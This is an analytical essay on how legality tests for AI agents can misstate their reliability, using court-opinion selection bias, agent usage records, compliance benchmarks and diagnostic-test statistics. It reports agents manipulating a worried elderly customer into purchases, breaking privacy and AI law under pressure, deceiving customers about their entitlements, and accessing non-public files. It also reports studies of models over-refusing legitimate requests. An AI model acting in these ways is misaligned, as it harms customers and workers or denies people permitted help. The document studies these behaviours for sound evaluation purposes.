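A classifier given only 4% of the phrases did better than the law students. But removing those phrases hardly lowered the full classifier's score, so it could perform well without them. The researchers infer that models can find useful legal information in judgments after the obvious clues have been removed.

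This inference depends on how well the list captures the clues, and it may not capture them well. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on only 73%. DeepSeek's choices matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. It may have helped to predict wins because workers often win such claims, not because it revealed the tribunal's decision.

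The list may also have been missing many clues, and deleting phrases cannot restore facts that the tribunal left out. The small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the remaining text was neutral. A more direct check is to train models on documents from before the ruling. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Medvedeva and colleagues that did this for the European Court of Human Rights and found that predictions got worse. The earlier documents might also have lacked relevant facts, so the missing clues may not explain all of that decline.

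The size of this effect for an AI agent is uncertain. The classifiers learned from thousands of labelled judgments which phrases went with which results, whereas an agent in a legality test normally faces each scenario without such training. But an agent could still find a clue in a background file that says an employee "failed to" give notice. The most worrying result for a test builder may be that so many claims contained clues to the outcome even though the summaries were supposed to omit it.

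### Biases in legal text collections for AI

AI researchers often use collections shaped by several of these kinds of selection. The Caselaw Access Project, from which Fan and colleagues took their HIPAA cases, consists of decisions that appeared in printed volumes. Its coverage of federal trial courts is probably closer to the 2% of EEOC suits with a printed opinion than to the 10% with an opinion in a database. GPT-4 extracted the facts of those cases from opinions that contained only what a judge had selected, and the people who corrected its work could not restore anything the opinions omitted.

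Shortening an opinion can remove much of its detail. The factual summaries in the UK study averaged about 80 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or a few sentences. A summary of the packer's case might keep the seven absences and the text message but omit the message's date, which could decide whether she gave notice in time. Leaving out details makes the test simpler, and the loss may be worst in boundary cases, where small facts matter most.

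These collections are often used to predict judgments. Mahari and colleagues reviewed 171 papers citing an earlier survey of legal language technology, and about 20% worked on that task, more than on any other. They warn that models trained on published judgments may learn judges' peculiarities instead of the best legal reasoning. An agent trained this way could do well on a test drawn from the same courts but worse on an employer's ordinary files.

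The opinions that are easiest to collect are probably also the most likely to have been in language models' training data. Watson and colleagues warn that a model may have memorized a case or been trained on later commentary about it. This seems especially likely for a famous Supreme Court decision, which lawyers and journalists discuss for years, and much less likely for a trial judge's unexplained order in PACER. A test made from well-known opinions could therefore pose unusually difficult legal questions whose answers were already in the agent's training data.

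## What legal situations do AI agents meet in use?

Nobody appears to have counted the legal situations that AI agents meet. The best public evidence of what agents do comes from AI developers' usage records, which do not show whether the work was lawful. In those records, most of the work is low-risk, and about half is software engineering. Legality tests built from statutes and ordinary office tasks avoid the selection effects of litigation, but researchers have mostly chosen situations where the law was clear and the agent had some reason to break it. Scores on these tests therefore do not show how often agents break the law in use.

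### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a command, looking up a record or sending a message. Anthropic sampled the calls at random from customers who build their own products on its Claude models. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent.

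About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval for certain actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A letter dismissing the packer would probably belong to this group.

A person can be involved in an agent's work without checking whether its actions are lawful. A manager who approves a batch of letters, for example, might read them only for spelling. People also seem to supervise harder tasks less. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, although experienced users also interrupted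 the agent more often. Someone at a company using an agent might still stop some of its violations, so the agent's score in a test where it works alone is not the rate at which the company would break the law.

Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Whole sessions show more than isolated actions do, but these sessions all come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

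Neither study set out to measure whether agents obeyed the law. In the study of tool calls, a Claude model rated the risk of each action from 1 to 10, based on how much harm could follow if something went wrong. These ratings are a poor measure of legality. Looking up patients' medical records received a fairly high average rating of 4.4, although hospital staff do this lawfully every day. An agent that copied a few unnecessary personal details into a spreadsheet might receive a low rating and still break European privacy law.

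Anthropic also lists limits that matter for inferring legal exposure. It could analyse tool calls only one at a time, and an action's legality often depends on what came before it. For example, opening a worker's medical certificate is lawful if the purpose is to approve her leave, but may not be if it is to decide whom to dismiss. Long tasks also carry too much weight, because an agent that edits a program 200 times counts 200 times. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data. They believe many of the riskiest actions were tests, not real work. Agents built on other companies' models may do different things.

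These averages would be little help to the warehouse company, since so little of the traffic is office work like its own. The company would learn more from its agent's records.

### How this work differs from litigated disputes

Most of what agents do is probably routine and undisputed, like most personnel work. In a month, the warehouse company's agent might process thousands of payslips and leave requests but only one absence like the packer's.

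Agents can also do a small harm many times. Suppose the personnel agent underpays each of 800 workers by five minutes a shift. If they work 250 shifts a year at $18 an hour, each worker loses $375 and the company saves $300,000. Few would sue over $375. US workers can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, but the resulting opinion would describe a dispute over hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agent never faces a decision of that size, because the total comes from making the same five-minute mistake 200,000 times.

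Some victims don't know that a violation has occurred. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) places service agents in eight fields where a real rule entitles the customer to one outcome and the agent's fictional employer prefers another. A customer who believes a false answer about what she is owed will not complain. In *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026), the research foundation Aithos describes a team leader who asks an agent to judge employees' engagement from their workplace messages. Aithos counts this as inferring emotions at work, which the EU's AI Act prohibits, but the employees might never learn about it.

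Agents also have duties that courts have had little or no chance to interpret. In another scenario from Aithos, a user tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and pretend to be human, which the foundation treats as a breach of the AI Act. A human secretary cannot break that rule, so no ruling about a secretary could be used to label the scenario. Even an old duty may be hard to apply to software. Courts have long decided how careful a clerk should be, but the standard of care for AI agents was still being discussed at the Cambridge workshop, according to Lawfare. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats it as an open question which laws a particular AI system should follow.

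Judges usually consider conduct after someone claims it caused harm, but an agent has to decide before it acts. If a personnel agent drafts an unlawful letter and a manager deletes it, nobody has a claim, but a tester would still want to know about the draft. Agents can also avoid a violation by asking first. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. People who ask first and receive good advice seldom become defendants, so judicial opinions contain few examples of this behaviour.

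Disclosures can reveal conduct that no court has considered. In one incident that became public in 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Unauthorized access is illegal in many countries, but a disclosure does not establish whether this access was unlawful or who would be responsible. As of October 2026, no published judgment appears to deal with the incident, so a test builder who relied on court opinions would miss it. Disclosed incidents are not a random sample either, because someone has to notice what the agent did and then choose or be obliged to make it public.

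### Tests that start from a legal rule

Test builders can cover conduct that has never reached a court by starting from a statute and inventing a task in which the agent could break it. Lichkovski and colleagues wrote 60 requests for agents at organisations in the EU, then used a language model to expand them to 600. The requests concern data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. The users never ask for anything illegal, but an agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. The seven models tested acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of runs, depending on the model.

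The researchers wanted to find the base rate of illegal conduct among agents deployed in the EU. That would require a sample of real requests, but they wrote the requests themselves, though they adapted the agents' standing instructions from industry practice. For the best model, they report a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. This margin covers chance variation among requests like theirs, but not the possibility that real employees ask for different things.

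Lichkovski and colleagues also discarded runs in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category. They blame the reworded requests, which were of lower quality than the originals. But if some agents did not use the tool because they had noticed a legal problem, discarding those runs would make the agents look less law-abiding than they were.

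Aithos built LARA, a test in which an agent cannot carry out its instructions without breaking a provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. Another AI model plays the user, reads the agent's internal reasoning and keeps up the pressure if the agent resists. In one of the ten scenarios, an elderly woman contacts customer service because routine notifications from her device worry her. The agent has instructions to sell upgrades to every customer, and all the models tested used her worry to press her to buy one. In more than 3,000 runs across all scenarios, 12 models obeyed the law between 7% and 54% of the time.

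Aithos warns that these rates "do not generalize to expected behavior across real deployment contexts". The rates compare how well the models resist pressure to break the law. An agent with a 54% score could have very few violations in a company that never told it to break the law, and many more in one that told it to every day.

The foundation's follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), tested whether a careful company could solve the problem with better instructions. The researchers told the agents to obey EU law, gave them the relevant text and described the violations to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

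A reader objected that the agents still had instructions to do something illegal, so the title wrongly suggested that they had broken the law on their own initiative. A reply defended the scenarios as realistic, because a legal department might write one instruction and a marketing department the other. The objection correctly limits the result to agents with contradictory orders. The usage studies do not show whether such orders are common enough to worry about.

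Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, automate the whole process. Their system extracts rules from laws, security standards and company policies. For each rule, it writes a task in which obeying the rule gets in the way of finishing the job. It then adds pressure on a scale from zero to five, such as an order from a senior executive or an urgent deadline. Finally, it checks everything the agent did and any steps the agent skipped, such as confirming that someone had consented.

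This approach lets a tester count how many rules the scenarios cover. But the count doesn't measure how much of the agent's work they cover, because a rule the personnel agent meets every hour counts the same as one it will never meet.

### Tests that start from office work

Other researchers start with an ordinary task and change the circumstances. In *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, Aka, Kwon and Kolt (2026) chose four routine corporate acts: editing documents, trading shares, requesting payment and approving communications. Each can become unlawful because of surrounding events, such as an investigation or a bankruptcy. For example, deleting old drafts may be good housekeeping until investigators ask for them, after which it may be destruction of evidence.

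This design tests whether an agent notices the fact that matters, and the lawful versions show whether it refuses too much. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones, while some others refused too much. Models did better when they could reason before answering and when they worked as agents instead of only chatting. These results are much more encouraging than LARA's. Differences between the two studies in the pressure on the agent and the choice of laws may each explain part of the gap. The four corporate scenarios and ten European ones cannot establish which result is closer to ordinary use.

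In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an AI agent recommended suppliers for a fictional company called MidCo. The researchers varied background details, such as whether a local newspaper had recently written about firms that did not use certified suppliers. They also varied how firmly the agent's standing instructions required it to obey the law. A judge would have little reason to mention most of these details in an opinion, but an agent at work would see them and might act on them.

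Hui and colleagues studied the effect of instructions in more detail. They had 11 models choose images for a web page, merchandise and a presentation to investors, and gave the same tasks to 176 people without legal training. The images came from a folder of 200, half of them under copyright. The table shows how often each group chose a copyrighted image, as a range across tasks and models. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

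| Instruction about copyright | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect it | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

Half the images were restricted, so choosing at random would produce a violation half the time. The models did little better than that when nobody mentioned copyright. In a sample of 100 violations, about 45% came from agents that had never opened the file containing the copyright notice. The even split helps researchers compare models, but it does not come from real company folders. An equally careless agent would infringe less often in a folder with few restricted images.

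The wording of the request mattered as much as the choice of model. To predict how often an agent will infringe, a tester would therefore need to know which images users have, how often they mention copyright, and what they say about it. The human figures are rough because each combination of task and instruction had only about 15 participants.

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested 18 models on hiring by having them choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under US federal law, so random selections would be 25% unlawful on average. The models were given realistic details of the duties and working conditions for 20 jobs from a US government database of occupations. With only this information, no model's selections were more than 6.6% unlawful on average.

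The researchers then added company memos. One stated an internal policy requiring interviewers to assess prohibited subjects, and another passed on an insurer's demand that candidates have no existing medical conditions. Under these two memos, more than 40% of the questions the worst models chose were unlawful. Models were especially likely to choose questions that sounded practical, such as one about childcare arrangements.

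Newer models sometimes did far better than older ones from the same company. Under the insurance memo, the violation rate fell from 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Naming the relevant laws in the prompt also helped, cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's average under the memos from 36.9% to 1.2%. A company may therefore learn little from a published violation rate about a newer model, or about one with different standing instructions.

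### How test builders select their scenarios

Imperial and colleagues come closest to sampling real-world situations. They began with the 3,000 websites that Chrome users visited most in February 2026, then removed adult sites, most non-English sites and sites unreachable from the United States. Of the 1,895 they kept, 1,626 prohibited automated copying and 269 did not. They chose to keep these proportions instead of creating an even split.

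The sample was drawn from popular websites, though, not from the sites that people ask agents to copy. A researcher might mostly send an agent to government databases, and a shop might send one to its competitors. The task is also the same every time, so the sample cannot show how often copying comes up in an agent's work. Given a plain request to copy the page, five of the six agents almost never held back when the site prohibited copying. This is good evidence of how those agents respond to the task, but not of how often they break websites' terms in general.

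Imperial and colleagues also removed websites that allowed copying only under certain conditions, so that every site would clearly belong to one group or the other. Hui and colleagues similarly excluded situations in which a company could plausibly argue fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Nghiem and colleagues included an unlawful question only if official guidance named it or a narrow class of questions that included it. They left out hiring decisions because the legality of a hiring decision depends more on how the employer treated other candidates.

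These choices make the labels more reliable but introduce another selection effect. Researchers who need undisputed answers tend to leave out borderline cases, which may be overrepresented in a collection of judicial opinions. The filtering is incomplete because even clear guidance can leave room for disagreement. The lawyers who checked the interview questions agreed with 97.7% of the lawful labels but only 86.7% of the unlawful ones, mainly because some questions are unlawful only in certain contexts.

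Several of the tests also probably contain more temptation to break the law than ordinary work does. This is reasonable, because a scenario in which no agent would break the law reveals no differences between agents. But the researchers chose the amount of pressure without evidence of how often agents face it.

A company might accept an agent that breaks the law less often than the human who would otherwise do the job. Unrepresentative scenarios can establish this only if the comparison comes out the same way across the situations that matter. Nghiem and colleagues gave their task to human resources professionals as well. When both the professionals and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a description of the job's duties, 1.2% of the questions the professionals chose were unlawful, and none of the model's were. After both had read the memo about company policy, 11.6% of the professionals' questions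 and 63.4% of the model's were unlawful. Whether the model would break the law less often than the people it replaced therefore depends on how often companies send such memos, which nobody has measured.

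## How can a test drawn from opinions misstate an agent's reliability?

An agent's score on a legality test is an average across clearly lawful, boundary and clearly unlawful situations, so it depends on the share of each kind in the test. These shares are the test's case mix. If the agent's work has a different case mix, the score may be a poor guide to how often the agent will err in that work, and the worse of two agents may even score higher.

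### Two agents whose ranking reverses

Suppose the warehouse company is choosing between two personnel agents, A and B. It tests both on scenarios from court opinions, most of them boundary cases, although nearly all of its own tasks are clearly lawful. The numbers are fictional.

| | Clearly lawful | Boundary | Clearly unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Share of the company's tasks | 95% | 4% | 1% |
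| Agent A's error rate | 6% | 20% | 1% |
| Agent B's error rate | 1% | 35% | 2% |

An error on a clearly lawful task is an over-refusal, and an error on a clearly unlawful task is a violation. An error on a boundary task can be either.

An agent's overall error rate is the sum of its three error rates, each multiplied by the share of tasks it applies to. For agent A on the test, this is:

0.15 × 6% + 0.70 × 20% + 0.15 × 1% = 15.1%

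Agent B errs on 25.0% of the test, so the company would choose A. But in the company's own work, A errs on 6.5% of tasks and B on 2.4%. Over 10,000 tasks, A would refuse 570 clearly lawful ones and B would refuse 95. A's better judgement in boundary cases would result in only 60 fewer errors than B, because only 400 of the tasks are boundary cases.

A makes five more errors than B in every 100 clearly lawful tasks, but 15 fewer in every 100 boundary tasks. B therefore makes fewer errors overall if clearly lawful tasks are more than about three times as common as boundary tasks.

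The test's 70% share of boundary cases is deliberately high, and there is little evidence that most opinions concern such cases. But the reversal does not require so many. If the clear cases were half lawful and half unlawful, A would do better on any test with more than about 12% boundary cases. A tester who knows the three error rates and the company's case mix can correct the average by reweighting the rates to match that mix, but a single published score is not enough to make this correction.

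Language models' error rates vary between kinds of legal situation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, turned descriptions of crimes from Chinese and US court judgments into 5,747 requests for help, covering 269 types of offence. The models only had to answer the requests, not act as agents. They helped less often with violent crimes and crimes that carry long prison terms than with common, less extreme ones, such as illegal gambling and disorderly conduct. A test with too many serious crimes would therefore make these models look safer than a test that reflected the usual mix of cases in criminal courts.

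The collection also has an extreme case mix, because every request is for help with something illegal. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 had the best safety score for both countries, refusing to help with 83% of the Chinese requests and 85% of the US ones. But it correctly identified the legal risk in only 0.1% and 3.4% of its answers, respectively. A model that refused nearly everything without understanding the law could produce the same pattern.

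Some AI developers warn about case mix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation built from conversations that the company's existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent its average traffic, and it has a separate evaluation with representative prompts. Choosing cases this way may also make newer models look better than they are. If a new model fails just as often as an old one but in different conversations, it will do better on a set of the old model's failures.

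### How much harm each error does

An error rate gives every error the same weight. If the personnel agent needlessly refuses to send a letter, a manager may lose a few minutes, but if it sends an unlawful dismissal, a worker may lose her job and the company may face a lawsuit.

Suppose an error on a clearly lawful task does one unit of harm, an error on a boundary task does five, and an error on a clearly unlawful task does 500. The average harm per task in the company's work is then:

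Agent A: 0.95 × 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.20 × 5 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 500 = 0.147

Agent B: 0.95 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.35 × 5 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 500 = 0.180

A is now the better choice, although it makes almost three times as many errors as B. Over 10,000 tasks, B commits two clear violations and A commits one, and B's extra violation does as much harm as 500 needless refusals.

The original test also favoured A, but by coincidence. With the other two weights unchanged, A does less harm than B only if a clear violation is more than 175 times as bad as a needless refusal. A company that thinks a clear violation is 100 times as bad should choose B. A tester who recommends either agent therefore has to state both the case mix and the weights.

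The result also depends on a difference that a test of ordinary size could not reliably detect. In a test of 1,000 scenarios, 150 would be clearly unlawful. On average, A would fail one or two of these and B would fail three, but two equally good agents could easily differ by that much by chance. The company would need to give each agent about 2,300 clearly unlawful scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

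Existing legality tests often leave out severity. Lichkovski and colleagues score a run zero if the agent does anything unlawful, whether once or several times. By contrast, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. It also counts failing to recommend appropriate care as a harm, much as a legality test can count over-refusal.

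The medical researchers chose these weights partly because the resulting rankings were stable. Stability helps when comparing models, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. If the warehouse company used the same weights for its three kinds of error, A and B would nearly tie, at 0.123 and 0.126.

Graders may also disagree about what is harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) had several language models rate the harm in an AI system's medical answers. One grader's scores for social harm were about twice the group's average, and another's for informational harm were 40% of the average. The graders also rated 13.4% of the system's answers as critically harmful on one set of medical questions but 2.9% on another. The sets differ in more than difficulty, so case mix may explain only part of that gap.

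### When most warnings are false alarms

Suppose the personnel agent flags tasks it classifies as unlawful so a manager can check them. It flags 95% of unlawful tasks and 5% of lawful ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 tasks if half are unlawful, as they might be in a test, and if 1% are.

| | Half are unlawful | One in 100 is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful tasks the agent flags | 4,750 | 95 |
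| Lawful tasks the agent flags | 250 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 16% |
| Unlawful tasks the agent misses | 250 | 5 |

The agent is equally good at recognising unlawful tasks in both columns. Its flags are less reliable in the second because that column has many more lawful tasks it can flag by mistake. Statisticians call the share of tasks that are unlawful the base rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same effect in diagnosis: as a disease becomes rarer, a positive result is less likely to be right and a negative result is more likely to be right.

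A manager who expects 95% of the flags to be right will find that five out of six are false alarms. She may then start approving flagged tasks without reading them, and the agent would prevent very few violations. If one task in 100 is unlawful, the agent would have to flag only about 1% of lawful tasks, instead of 5%, for half its flags to be right.

Court opinions cannot supply the missing base rate of unlawful conduct, because how often it appears in them depends on who sues, who settles and which rulings judges explain in writing.

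Test builders who choose equal numbers of lawful and unlawful scenarios have the same problem as medical researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that such a study cannot directly measure how often a positive result is right, because the researchers decided how many sick people to include.

A tester could calculate with the company's own base rate. But this works only if the agent still flags 95% of unlawful tasks and 5% of lawful ones at the company, and those rates may change if the company's tasks are easier or harder than those in the test.

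### How case mix affects medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. A test for a disease can look more accurate when the patients are obviously ill or obviously healthy than when many are in between. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, investigated why many promising tests had later proved worthless. One of the two main problems they found was that studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people.

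*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the effect with a model that resembles Priest and Klein's. Each patient has a true value, such as a blood sugar level, and a cutoff separates patients with the disease from those without it. The test only estimates the true value, so it is most likely to be wrong about patients near the cutoff. An agent deciding whether the packer's message gave enough notice is like a test of a patient near the cutoff, because a small misjudgement could put its answer on the wrong side of the legal standard.

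In the simulations, 20% of people have the disease. When many people are near the cutoff, the test detects 85% of those with the disease and gives the right result for 95% of those without it. When few people are near the cutoff, the figures are 98% and 99%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example that combines the spectrum effect with the base rate. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, and 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have one. In a study that compared hospital patients known to have infections with unrelated patients who had none, the test gave the right result for 97% of each group. From these figures, he would expect 78% of his positive results to be right. In a study of the general population, the test detected only 72% of infections and correctly cleared 92% of people without one, so only half of his positive results would be right.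 Both calculations already use the 10% base rate, so adjusting for it would not have corrected the first study's misleading figures.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that these two accuracy rates can vary but advises readers to treat them as stable in practice. That advice is risky for legality tests because the share of boundary cases could differ greatly between a collection of opinions and an agent's work.

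The effect also appears in real data. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) compared several Covid antibody tests using blood from residents of Tirschenreuth, Germany. They used a laboratory measurement of whether the blood could neutralise the virus as the correct answer. They then recalculated the results without the 241 of 856 samples that had intermediate measurements.

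Every test looked better once the doubtful cases were removed. One detected nearly 10 percentage points more of the positive samples, and the new figures closely matched the manufacturers' claims. The ranking of two Roche tests also changed. The one that had been best at detecting positive samples, at 97.2%, gained about two points, while the other gained about seven and reached 100%. The final difference was less than a point and may not matter, but the new ranking shows that removing doubtful cases can change which test comes first.

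Reviews of many studies have found similar results. They compare tests by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. According to Pavlou and colleagues, a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues found that recruiting patients and healthy people separately inflated this ratio about threefold. With that much inflation, a test that correctly classifies 90% of each group would appear to classify about 94% of each correctly.

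Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies and found an even larger effect, nearly fivefold, when researchers compared severe cases with healthy people. But only five studies made this comparison, and the uncertainty ranges from a reduction of about 40% to a 37-fold increase.

The same analysis compared studies that included only patients whose doctors had referred them for the test with studies that included everyone with certain symptoms. The test looked about half as good in the studies of referred patients, enough to turn 90% accuracy for patients with and without the disease into about 86%. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors may skip the test both when they strongly suspect the disease and when it seems unlikely. If so, the studies of referred patients are a closer parallel to litigation, because they lack the clear cases at both ends, as trials do in the Priest-Klein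 model.

Rutjes and colleagues also warn that a study will underestimate a test's accuracy if it leaves out clear cases because confirming the diagnosis is expensive or invasive. A court ruling is likewise an expensive way to confirm whether conduct was lawful.

Samples of extreme cases therefore make a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is, and samples with many boundary cases should make it look less accurate. If opinions over-represent boundary cases, a legality test drawn from them will probably understate how often an agent gets ordinary tasks right. Tests that leave out doubtful situations, as those by Hui and colleagues and Nghiem and colleagues did, should overstate it. The medical studies cannot show how large either effect would be for an AI agent. Judges who make the facts sound clearer than they were could also partly offset the understatement.

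A test based on enforcement records may also contain conduct that was unusually easy to recognise. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research on police officers trained to recognise drug use. In a laboratory study, the officers were less accurate when people had taken a lower dose of any drug the researchers tested in this way. Two other studies included only drivers already arrested for drug-impaired driving. The criticism would apply equally to a legality test made from violations obvious enough for a regulator to notice.

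Testers can also create a spectrum effect after running a test by discarding inconclusive results. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of heart scans in which some images were unreadable. When researchers counted these in the way least favourable to the scan, the scan scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other ways of handling them gave scores between 0.96 and 0.99. A tester who ignores runs in which an agent stops or fails to use the right tool could similarly overstate the agent's reliability.

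### When another court might have disagreed

The two-agent example assumed that every label was correct. But in a boundary case, a different judge might have ruled the other way on the same facts. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) examines cases that divided the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. It attributes some of the disagreement to genuine ambiguity, where the legal sources can justify more than one result. Other possible causes are complicated facts and the social or political setting.

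Suppose that 30% of equally qualified courts would disagree with the majority in each boundary case (this figure is also fictional). An agent that always took the majority view would match a single court's ruling in only 70% of these cases. If boundary cases made up 70% of the test, the agent would appear to err on 21% of the test even if it made no mistakes on the clear cases.

Noisy labels also make it harder to tell good agents from bad ones. Let e be how often an agent departs from the majority view, and let d be the share of courts that would do so. If the two are independent, the agent's apparent error rate is:

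e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d

The first term covers cases in which only the agent departs from the majority, and the second covers cases in which only the court does. When both depart, they agree with each other, so the tester marks the agent right.

If agent A departs from the majority view in 20% of boundary cases and B in 35%, their apparent error rates are 38% and 44%. The apparent gap is six percentage points, while the true gap is 15. If courts were evenly divided, every agent would appear to err half the time, however it made its decisions. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would make the apparent rates more precise but no closer to the true ones.

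An agent that relies only on the law and the facts should not be able to match much more than 70% of these rulings over a large test. A score of 85% would suggest that it had seen the rulings in training, found clues in the judges' accounts or learned how particular judges decide. Testers could misread that score as a sign of excellent legal judgement.

Medical tests can also look worse than they are when the answers used to grade them are wrong. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for diagnosing Covid. The scans detected 97% of infections but appeared to rule out infection in only 25% of people without one. The researchers decided who was infected using a laboratory test that can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been correct.

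A medical test can look more accurate than it is if it tends to be wrong about the same patients as the diagnoses used to check it. The same could happen to an agent that learned law from the judges who supplied the labels. It might repeat their mistakes and be marked correct.

A binding ruling from a higher court removes much of this uncertainty. Without such a ruling, a tester could give boundary errors less weight. *First, do NOHARM*, for example, gives actions of uncertain value a third of the usual weight.

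### What might happen if developers tune agents on opinions?

Developers may use scenarios from opinions to tune an agent, by training it further or by adjusting its instructions until its score improves. Even just choosing between versions by test score could cause harm. If agents A and B were versions of the same product, a developer who kept the one with the better score would keep A, which makes almost three times as many errors in the company's work. The error rates are fictional, but the conclusion follows from them by arithmetic.

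Further training could also teach an agent the wrong base rate. Suppose half the training scenarios are unlawful, and the agent learns to refuse any task that is more likely to be unlawful than lawful. It then meets a task with features that are 1.5 times as common among unlawful tasks as among lawful ones. In the training set, such a task has a 60% chance of being unlawful, so the agent refuses. At a company where one task in 100 is unlawful, the chance is only about 1.5%, so nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes. An agent that screens suspicious payments might instead carry out tasks it should refuse, if unlawful tasks were more common in its work than in its training.

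Training on single rulings may also make an agent too confident in boundary cases, especially if it memorises the results. An agent trained on many similar cases with different outcomes could instead learn that the law was uncertain.

Researchers have observed excessive refusals, but the studies do not trace them to training on court opinions. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 configurations of language models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refuse too often in criminal law. A model that had learned to expect lawbreaking might behave this way, but general safety training could have the same effect.

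Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on one set of scenarios can fail to improve behaviour on another. They trained models on widely used safety datasets and tested them on the requests taken from court judgments. Training the models to imitate the example answers made them less safe with several of the datasets. Training them to prefer better answers over worse ones helped more, but the overall improvement was small.

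That experiment is the reverse of the one a legality tester would need, which would train an agent on court opinions and then observe it doing ordinary work. The harm from such training is therefore still only a prediction. Developers could check for it by giving an agent the same clearly lawful tasks before and after the training and comparing how many it refuses.

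## When are boundary cases the right test?

Boundary cases can be useful for finding out what makes an agent fail and for checking whether it grasps a particular legal distinction, even if they make up a much larger share of the test than of the agent's ordinary work. But a test made mostly of boundary cases is a poor way to predict how many mistakes the agent will make in that work.

### Three purposes of testing

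To estimate how often its personnel agent will break the law, the warehouse company needs test scenarios that match the mix of the agent's tasks, or enough information about the mix of each to reweight the results.

The proportions matter much less when the company is looking for weaknesses. If the agent sends the packer's dismissal letter in eight runs out of ten, it has a fault, however rarely workers send messages like hers. The company could then require a manager to read any message that mentions a hospital. A tester looking for weaknesses should concentrate on situations where the agent seems likely to fail.

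A test that finds no weaknesses is harder to interpret than one that finds some. An agent that passes 300 scenarios without a failure could still plausibly fail 1% of scenarios of the same kind. It might also fail in situations the test doesn't cover. A test built from court opinions leaves out violations that nobody discovered, which are the kind an AI henchman would choose.

To check whether the agent grasps a legal distinction, the company needs scenarios that differ only in the fact that matters. One version of the packer's file could contain her original message, which the judge found sufficient. In the other, she writes only that she will not be in, and nobody at the company knows why. The agent should hold the letter in the first version and send it in the second. An agent that ignored the messages would still get half the scenarios right, so the company should give credit only when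 the agent gets both versions right. The result would not depend on how common either message is at the company.

### The case for using court opinions

Boundary cases are useful for telling capable agents apart. AI systems' knowledge of the law has improved quickly. Lawfare reports that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. If every agent knows the basic rules, a tester may need harder questions to find out which one applies them best.

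Boundary cases are better for telling apart the two fictional personnel agents, A and B, because the agents' error rates differ far more on these cases than on clearly unlawful ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need to give each agent about 140 boundary scenarios, compared with about 2,300 clearly unlawful ones.

This advantage shrinks if the labels are unreliable. If 30% of courts would have ruled the other way in each boundary case, the tester would need about 1,050 boundary scenarios.

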